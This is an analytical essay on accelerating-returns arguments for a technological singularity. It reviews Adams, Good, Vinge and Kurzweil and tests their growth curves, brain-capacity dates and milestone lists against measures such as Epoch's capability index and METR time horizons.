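# Accelerating-returns arguments for a technological singularity, and whether progress has a known end point

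## What the argument claims and the growth curves it uses

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology changes human life so deeply that life afterwards has little in common with life before. The accelerating-returns argument, one of several for the idea, starts from the history of technology. Its central claim is that each advance makes later advances come faster. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, gave the best-known version and expects the event in 2045.

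The argument claims that progress speeds up because better technology gives people better means of improving technology. Proponents say the record of past progress shows this acceleration as a curve that anyone can extend into the future. They conclude that the curve will soon cross a threshold, a level or rate of progress at which the transformation of human life begins.

A reader can accept part of the argument and reject the rest. Computers help engineers design computers, but the next computer may still take as long to design as the last one, because the design problems also get harder. And even if progress is speeding up, someone has to know where the threshold is before calling it close.

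### Where the idea came from

The American historian Henry Adams used coal output to measure progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the world's coal output, measured as useful power, had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same ratio to steamships. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes.

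In a 1909 essay, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams proposed a steeper curve. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, gives an electric phase of about seventeen and a half years, then a final phase of about four, which brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025. Both dates have now passed. The rule's results also depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase is 3,600 long and its square root is 60, so the electric phase would last only five years. Adams got his date by deciding which phase was the last, because the rule itself has no end point. Continued past his final phase, it gives phases of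 about 2 years, then 1.4, and never less than one. He left open what would follow the limit, and considered both a long stationary period and human control of cosmic forces possible.

The word "singularity" came later, in an obituary of John von Neumann by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958, *John von Neumann*). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave the subject one sentence, and it is unclear from that sentence which of the two men chose the word.

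The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines that design machines into the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

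Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Good's machine with the word "singularity" from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also wrote that the forecast might fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because the hardware of the day could then fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude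 (a factor of ten billion). In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never happen.

Kurzweil turned the idea into a general "law of accelerating returns", which he proposed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated in a 2001 essay, and made the basis of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept his predicted date for the singularity. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of long-range predictions about AI, that Kurzweil differs from Vinge mainly in separating any single technology from technology as a whole. In Kurzweil's view, a single technology improves for a while and then levels off, but technology as a whole keeps accelerating because new technologies take over from exhausted ones.

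### Four meanings of "singularity"

These writers' predictions differed. Fisher and Severini cite a survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found nine overlapping versions of the singularity. Four meanings are enough to judge the argument.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. For example, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9 and 100 when t is 9.99, but it has no finite value when t is 10.

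If a formula of this kind described technology, it would give an exact date for the singularity. But no physical quantity becomes infinite, so growth would have to stop following the formula before that date.

Vinge's black hole metaphor describes a limit to prediction. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he explained that he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He did not apply this limit strictly, since much of his 1993 paper discusses what might come afterwards, including human extinction.

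Good's intelligence explosion is a process that needs a loop in which machines design better machines, each generation faster than the last. "Singularity" can also mean a stated level of capability, such as AI that matches people across most tasks, or the fusion of human and machine intelligence that Kurzweil expects. People could reach such a level slowly and predictably, without that loop.

Some writers combine the different meanings of "singularity". Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human). Yet he also described the work of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to treat the coming step as a greater break than earlier ones. Vinge held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity,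 and that without it faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

A hypothetical example shows how much the meanings of "singularity" differ. Suppose that price-performance, the computing speed one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, doubles every two years for forty years. That makes twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold gain. This record would help estimate when computing will reach a level of capability defined in calculations per second per dollar. It would not support a prediction of an infinite value, because forty more years at that pace would bring a large but finite number. It would not establish an intelligence explosion either, since human engineers may have done all the designing. And forty years of regular doubling would make price-performance easier to predict, which is, if anything, evidence against a limit to prediction.

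### Three curves

Write x for the level of whatever one measures, t for time in years, and dx/dt for the speed at which x is growing at a given moment. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = rx

where r is a constant. The speed is proportional to the level, so x grows by the same percentage every year. From a starting value x₀ the level after t years is x₀e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time, the time x takes to reach twice its size, is 0.693/r and never changes. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, however far off.

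Hyperbolic growth follows

dx/dt = kx²

where k is another constant. Here the percentage growth rate is kx, which rises as x rises. The level after t years is x₀/(1 − kx₀t), and it becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kx₀). Both equations belong to a family in which the level of technology, raised to some power, sets the speed of its own growth; any power above 1 gives an infinite value at a finite date.

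The logistic curve, or S-curve, follows

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling. While x is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away. Growth is fastest, in units added per year, at half the ceiling.

All three curves in the table start at 1, with r and k set to 0.1 and the ceiling set to 100, so each initially grows at about 10% a year.

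| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 20 | 7.39 | none | 6.95 |
| 40 | 54.6 | none | 35.5 |
| 60 | 403 | none | 80.3 |

After two years the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 3%, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide. The hyperbolic curve then quickly rises above the other two. The exponential and logistic curves stay close much longer. At year 20 both have grown about sevenfold and are still only 6% apart, although the logistic curve will level off at 100 and the exponential will pass 400 by year 60.

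The curves differ more clearly in their doubling times. The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbolic curve takes 5 years to double the first time, 2.5 the second and 1.25 the third. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the full series of intervals adds up to 10 years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before year 10. The logistic curve takes 7.0 years to go from 1 to 2 and 13.3 years to go from 32 to 64, and it never reaches 128.

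Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards until it is vertical, and logistic growth runs nearly straight before it flattens. The axis makes changes in the percentage growth rate easy to see, but it also makes large errors look small. On a chart that runs from one to a trillion, an error of a factor of two takes up only a fortieth of the height.

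Writers on the singularity often don't distinguish between the first two curves. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", and Fisher and Severini describe the original idea as exponential progress nearing something like a vertical limit. An exponential curve has no vertical limit, so someone who argues from one has to date the singularity by other means, usually by choosing a level of capability in advance.

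Judging an accelerating-returns argument then comes down to seven questions, best taken in this order:

1. What does the argument assume, and which meaning of "singularity" does its conclusion use?
2. Which measurable quantity stands for progress?
3. Which curve fits the record of that quantity, and is there any sign of a ceiling?
4. Does progress in fact speed up further progress, and how strongly?
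5. Can the shape of a curve show that a threshold is near?
6. Do people agree on what progress is progress towards?
7. Which end point should one measure from, and how far away is it?

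## Setting out Kurzweil's argument as premises

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, listed the claims that make up his law and then applied them to computers and the human brain. As a single argument, with the conclusion last, they are:

1. People use the more capable methods from one stage of technology to create the next stage.
2. The returns from technology, such as speed, power and cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially.
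3. Success attracts more money and effort, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. Each paradigm (one method of improving a technology, such as shrinking transistors) eventually runs out of potential, and then a new paradigm takes over, so growth continues.
5. The computing power that a fixed sum buys will therefore pass the capacity of one human brain, and later that of all human brains together.
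6. The software of human intelligence will follow the hardware.
7. Machines will then surpass people, people will merge with them, and human life will change profoundly.

Kurzweil's premise that people build new technology with existing technology is an observation. His example is the software that engineers use to design computers. Exponential returns and a rising growth rate are generalisations, because he found them in the records of particular technologies and extended them to technology as a whole. Paradigm succession is part observation and part forecast, because he counted at least four replacements in the history of computing and predicted the next one. The claims about the brain, the software and the transformation were forecasts when he wrote.

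To get from better tools to exponential growth, Kurzweil has to assume that the tools improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of design problems. He offered a simple mathematical model of how knowledge and computing power increase each other, and otherwise relied on historical records.

Those records covered computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing, internet hosts and the shrinking size of devices. He also treated biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process, with ever shorter gaps between milestones such as the first cells and the first humans. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that Kurzweil seems to have picked favourable examples and ignored plenty of technologies that break his law. This is a bigger problem for the claim about technology as a whole than for the claim about computers, which has its own data.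 In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil later stated the law for information technologies, which he said get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

### The record of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence in 2001 was a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted price-performance as the speed that $1,000 bought. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Doubling every two years multiplied price-performance by 256 between 1950 and 1966, whereas doubling every three years would have multiplied it by about 40.

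On a logarithmic axis, Kurzweil found that the machines followed a line that bent upwards rather than a straight one, and he called the pattern double exponential growth. The formula he fitted to it simplifies to

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and y is the year. The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Unlike a hyperbolic curve, it has a finite value at every date, and Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would remain finite. What he meant by "singularity" was change so fast and deep that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". It would only look infinite to people with today's minds.

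The evidence since then gives less support to a rising growth rate. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again within 25 years. A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, so this forecast requires one every ten months. In 2024, he plotted the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023 and described the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, which means a roughly constant exponential growth rate. He put the gain since 2005 at about 11,200 times, which works out at one doubling every sixteen months over the eighteen years to 2023.

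His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same eighteen years, nearly twenty times as much. The comparison is rough because he chose the machines for the two charts differently. Still, computers seem to have kept improving very quickly without their growth rate continuing to rise, which his argument claims it does.

### How a brain estimate becomes a date

To predict when computers would match the brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity in calculations per second. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his curve, $1,000 would buy that capacity in about 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains, 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, in about 2049.

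For his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity in four ways, using computer models of brain regions. The results ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2006, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*). He used 10¹⁶ to be cautious, since a larger estimate means a later date.

This hundredfold range shifts the forecast by only about six years. On the 2001 curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ calculations per second in about 2017 and 10¹⁶ in about 2023. Kurzweil calculated that even if the brain were a billion times more complex than he thought, the delay would be only about 24 years. This partly answers Vinge's worry that single neurons might compute far more than researchers believed. But the 24-year figure assumes that the growth rate keeps rising. At a constant sixteen months per doubling, the delay would be forty years.

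Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends on software as well as hardware. He expected personal computers to reach the brain's capacity by around 2020 and researchers to work out the brain's principles of operation by the mid-2020s. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that people take it for a human.

The date 2045 comes from a longer calculation. The steps below follow AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 book's argument by a group that studies the future of AI:

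1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing.
2. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers produced each year can perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. That roughly equals the capacity of all living human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second on its own. The computers produced each year then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
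4. Kurzweil judges that the change in the early 2030s is not yet profound enough to count as the singularity, and that the change in the mid-2040s is.

So the singularity that Kurzweil dates to 2045 is a level of capability that he chose. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the transformation should wait for a billionfold advantage when machines that match all of humanity might already be enough. On this view, the billionfold level might give a latest date for the transformation, but no reason to expect it on that date.

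The calculation also needs very fast growth. If $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ about fifteen years later, price-performance has to double every six months. AI Impacts also reports a figure for the early 2030s that is a thousand times higher, but even from there price-performance would have to double every nine months. If it doubled every sixteen months, as it did from 2005 to 2023, the same gains would take 40 years from the lower figure and about 27 from the higher one.

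### The dates in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that progress was on schedule for 2045. He described the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power of their own brains. This is also a level of capability, but it differs from the billionfold test because factories could produce all the computers in the 2005 calculation without anyone connecting them to a brain.

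Kurzweil told a San Francisco conference in April 2026 that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to a Korean newspaper report (이 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*). He also said that by the early 2030s people would find it hard to tell whether a thought came from their brain or from AI. His 2029 forecast is now harder to check, because people can disagree about whether a system is AGI, whereas the Turing test at least specifies a procedure.

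In November 2026, Kurzweil commented on merging with AI for Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He called machines a way of expanding who we are and said this "will expand exponentially", but he gave no dates.

By then several technology leaders were saying that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among them. Clark meant that AI was speeding up science so much that people would struggle to follow it. He could be right about that even if Kurzweil's merger of brains and machines is many years away or never happens.

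### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's best-known illustration of his law is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in 2000. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He added that the first 100 years' worth would take 25 calendar years.

Simple arithmetic reproduces both figures if every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then runs at twice the rate of 2000 and brings 20 years of progress. The second brings 40, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the rate of 2000, brings 10,240. The total is

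10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The first two decades produce 60 years of progress, measured at the 2000 rate. The third decade runs at eight times that rate, so the remaining 40 years of progress take five calendar years, bringing the total to 25 calendar years.

But the rate would rise during each decade, so counting the whole decade at its final rate overstates the total. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve 2^(t/10) from t = 0 to t = 100, which is about 14,800 years. The table compares these two counts with a third, which uses the rate at the start of each decade. All the figures are calculated from the same assumption about doubling, not from data.

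| Rate used for each decade | Years of progress in the century | Calendar years for the first 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at the end | 20,460 | 25 |
| Smoothly rising rate | 14,800 | 30 |
| Rate at the start | 10,230 | 34 |

The choice of method changes the total by a factor of two, but the doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the smooth count would give about 900 years.

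Kurzweil counts progress in "years of progress" at the 2000 rate, but nobody has measured how much progress the world made in 2000 in a way that allows a comparison with later years. His 25 calendar years have now passed. If he was right, the world made as much progress between 2000 and 2025 as it would have made in a century at the 2000 rate. There is no agreed way to check whether it did.

### The two premises that carry the conclusion

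The conclusion depends most on the premises that new computing paradigms will keep replacing old ones and that cheap computing will transform human life. Without new paradigms, computing power stops growing, perhaps long before it reaches the levels Kurzweil forecasts. If cheap computing does not transform human life, computing power can keep growing without a singularity.

Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve. In his history of computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, vacuum tubes to separate transistors, and separate transistors to integrated circuits, which hold many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, the trend in which engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, belongs to this fifth paradigm. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, because transistor features would by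 then be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over.

Succession keeps growth exponential only if each new paradigm arrives on time. Suppose each paradigm improves performance a thousandfold over twenty years, which is about ten doublings or one every two years, and then stalls. If engineers need another ten years to get each replacement working, the same gain takes thirty years and the average doubling time becomes three years. If the delays keep getting longer, progress slows even though every paradigm has a successor.

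Kurzweil expected further paradigms because he thought technology would not run short of resources in this century, unlike rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food and space. He argued that each stage of technology provides better tools for the next, while human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. This makes further paradigms plausible, but it does not show that they will arrive on time. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that extending an exponential trend is valid only if the paradigms to support it are available and will not saturate.

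The historical evidence for succession is also thin. It consists of four replacements, all in a technology famous for its steady improvement. The replacement of integrated circuits would be a further test, but computers still run on them, and in 2024 Kurzweil still wrote about the physical limits of transistors as something to come.

To get from computing power to transformation, Kurzweil's argument first needs software. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he thought the most compelling way to develop the software was to scan the brain and copy its methods. He argued that the brain's design must be manageable, because the genome that describes it holds only about a billion bytes, much of it repetition. In the 2005 book he added that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that he never compared the progress of software with that of hardware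 or measured it in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Researchers' understanding of the brain may also improve more slowly than the scans do.

AI has since improved greatly by other means. In 2024 Kurzweil credited new algorithms and large amounts of data for the recent breakthroughs, and in 2001 he had suggested that computers would one day learn by reading the world's literature. His forecast about software may therefore come true without a full understanding of the brain, but in that case the trend in brain scanning was poor evidence for the date.

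Human-level software would still not be a transformation. Kurzweil argued that a machine at the human level would "necessarily soar past it", because machines can share what they learn, calculate faster and remember more. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, who do a millennium of work in a year and use it to make themselves even more intelligent. This is an intelligence explosion like Good's, and a faster computer does not guarantee one. AI Impacts points out that machines can have some advantages over people without being better overall. Very fast scientists might also have to wait for experiments to run and factories to be built. Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would come from many technologies working together rather than from computing alone, but he calculated its date from the growth of computing.

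## Choosing what to measure

Kurzweil tracked price-performance, but he could have tracked the number of transistors on a chip, the output of an hour's work or the length of a human life. The choice matters because progress has no natural unit. Kurzweil's most general measure was "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose, but no instrument can measure that. Anyone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up has to pick a quantity to stand for it and a scale for that quantity, and either choice can decide the answer.

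### How a change of scale turns a line into an exponential

Suppose that one group of testers gives machines an ability score x, and that the best score rises by one point a year. A second group publishes 2^x instead, and a third publishes the logarithm of x.

| Year | x | 2^x | log₂ x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 2.32 |

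The first group sees steady progress, the second sees progress double every year, and the third sees it slow down. The machines and their ranking are the same in every column.

Arguing against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it, because exponential growth is linear on a logarithmic scale. He then set the problem aside and assumed that some reasonable scale exists.

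For some quantities, there is a good reason to prefer one scale. People can count and add up dollars, hours and deaths, so "twice as many" has a meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Another good reason to prefer a scale is that it predicts something else that matters. Earthquake magnitude, for example, is a logarithmic scale on which each extra unit means about 32 times as much energy. Whether an engineer should use magnitude or energy depends on which better predicts damage to buildings.

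A change of scale also does not affect when a given level is reached. In the table, x reaches 5 in the same year that 2^x reaches 32. So an argument that machines will reach a stated level by a stated date can still hold after a change of scale, but an argument that rests on acceleration alone may not.

### Epoch's index and task time horizons

AI researchers currently use one measure that rises in nearly a straight line and another that doubles every few months. The straight line comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula for the score a model should get on a test is

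expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the test results, without using release dates. Because the tests overlap, it can compare two models that never took the same one.

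The test results do not fix where the scale starts or how big a unit is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out that adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does multiplying every C and D by some factor and dividing the slopes by it. Epoch sets both the starting point and the unit by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and the index has no maximum.

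An index is useful because single tests can mislead. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes an improvement of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If models improved by a steady 15 points a year, this would take about 28 months on WeirdML and ten on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI might report a sudden leap.

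GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 167 on Epoch's index, or 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index to new results. Either figure means a rise of about 15 or 16 points a year since GPT-5. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. That is 24 points above GPT-5 in about fifteen months, or 19 a year. One record is weak evidence of a faster trend, especially because the highest of many uncertain scores is more likely to be too high than too low.

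The other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed, and reads off the task length at which the model's success rate is, say, 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, since the two hours refer to the time a person needs. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024.

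These two records agree. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year is about three doublings, or one every four months. Ho and colleagues also worked out a conversion from models that had both measurements. On their original scale, before Epoch rescaled it, a capability of C corresponds to a time horizon of about e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. The fit is good but inexact, with differences in C accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

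| Model | C | Time horizon from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Halfway point | 2.125 | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

If the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is split into two equal halves on the capability scale, the second half is seven times as large as the first when measured in minutes.

Test results cannot decide whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. In Epoch's formula, a model of capability C taking a benchmark of difficulty D has odds of success (the expected score divided by one minus that score) equal to e^(α(C − D)). Write Y for e^C and d for e^D, and the odds become (Y/d)^α. Both versions predict the same scores, but when C rises steadily, Y grows exponentially. Epoch calls its scale linear only in the sense that "in theory" a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other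 things people care about need not be linear in index points.

Time horizons are measured in hours, a unit of constant size. But the hours measure the length of a task, and nobody has shown that a two-day task takes twice the ability of a one-day task. It might take only a small fixed amount more.

A claim that progress has sped up is easier to defend than a claim about the shape of its curve. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Shifting or stretching the scale leaves that ratio unchanged. METR's drop in doubling time from seven months to four is a similar speedup, 1.75 times. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) similarly builds a price index for AI services on a capability scale whose origin and unit are arbitrary, and neither affects the index.

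By both measures, AI progress probably sped up in 2024. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the same method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contained none. Ho and colleagues think that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, explain the faster progress after September 2024. A single increase in pace falls short of Kurzweil's claim that the pace keeps rising.

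Other measures of capability give a different history. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi interprets OpenAI's figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a very large improvement with GPT-6.2. By Ho and colleagues' measure, models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those gains probably came from later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

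Rankings change with the measure too. Lee's breakdown gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes what a model can do, and that their selection of tests probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index and the time horizon can both be used to track progress on the tasks they include. Whether AI progress in general is accelerating depends on how much weight other abilities deserve and on what counts as an equal step.

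### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil also measured progress by how quickly major events follow one another. In 2001 he wrote that a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and only a few years by his own time. His 2005 book supports this with charts of great events in evolution and technology. The best known, "Countdown to Singularity", plots each event by how long ago it happened (horizontal axis) and how long it was until the next one (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, and the points run down towards the present in a fairly straight line.

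The physicist Theodore Modis collected much of the data for his own work, published in 2002, and described their sources and faults in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He gathered 302 events from fifteen timelines, looked for clusters of dates, and turned the clusters into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He counted only twelve of the timelines as independent, although he gave the number as thirteen elsewhere in the paper. One timeline consisted of his own guesses. Another, from a Nobel laureate, had no dates, so Modis supplied them. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only one dated timeline, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, covered the whole period.

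To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were about equally important. If I is that shared importance and Δt the gap before the next milestone, then

change = I/Δt

so a gap half as long counts as twice the change. Under this assumption, crowding and acceleration are the same thing. If the recent milestones matter less than the old ones, some or all of the acceleration disappears.

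It is hard to believe that the 28 milestones are equally important. One of them combines the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals appeared, with the first trees and the first reptiles, events spread over some 200 million years. Yet the transistor and the internet belong to separate milestones 45 years apart. Two Cambrian events 45 years apart would look simultaneous to us, even if both had left traces.

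Fading memory alone could produce the pattern. Imagine that one notable event happens every year, for ever, with no acceleration. Suppose that list-makers forget old events, so that an event T years old has a chance of 10/T of making the list. The expected numbers are:

| Years ago | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 23 | 4 years |
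| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 23 | 39 years |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 23 | 391 years |

The gaps shrink tenfold at each step towards the present, and on Kurzweil's axes they would form a straight line. Modis raised the same doubt about his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would remember either. He concluded that the exponential pattern could arise simply because events seem less important as time passes, in which case the crowding of recent events would not be evidence for a singularity in 2045 or at any other date.

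Kurzweil argues that the pattern does not depend on his own selection, because it appears in many lists by different people. This answers part of the objection, since if twelve people choose independently, their personal quirks tend to cancel and the random error in the average falls by a factor of about three and a half. But averaging does not reduce an error that all twelve share. Every compiler lived in the late twentieth century or soon after, knew more about recent events than ancient ones, and wanted a history that led up to people like themselves. The lists were also not fully independent, since Modis dated one from the others and guessed another while looking at the rest.

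A better test would compare milestone lists written in different periods. If historians writing in 1800 also found events crowding towards 1800, the crowding would come from when the lists were written. Some of the acceleration is surely real, because stone tools changed very little over hundreds of thousands of years and telephones have changed a great deal in fifty. The milestone charts cannot show how much of it is real, which we would need to know to make a forecast.

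Modis's data also show that the horizontal axis matters as much as the vertical one. When he extended an exponential curve through the milestones, the change at each milestone was about twice that at the previous one, so each gap between milestones was about half as long as the last. Growth that is exponential when plotted against milestone number is therefore hyperbolic when plotted against years. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018 and reached infinite change by about 2023. An S-curve fitted to the same milestones put the next one in 2033.

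### Inputs, capability and consequences

The measures discussed so far track different stages of progress. People invest money and computing power, machines become capable of more tasks, and then perhaps people live longer or produce more. A trend at one stage does not necessarily carry over to the next.

Inputs are the easiest to count. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. Kurzweil's 49-machine series tracks computing speed per dollar, which he preferred to a count of transistors because it also captures improvements in computer design. But input measures don't show how much capability the inputs produce. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of the computing used in training. By their central estimate, ten times as much computing adds about 0.39 units if the training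 methods stay the same, which their conversion formula turns into a time horizon about four times as long. A measure of computing also misses the effect of better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though the range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

Capability measures relate more directly to the claim about machines. For predictions of an intelligence explosion, the relevant capability is designing better AI, and a general index can hide a weakness in that area. Tests also tend to be tidier than real work, and developers can train models to do well on them.

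When most people talk about human life changing, they mean consequences. Fisher and Severini suggest that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given input, may be the closest available proxy for long-run progress. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen takes a similar view in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, which defines technological progress as doing more with less and treats gains in wealth, health and education as usually coming with it.

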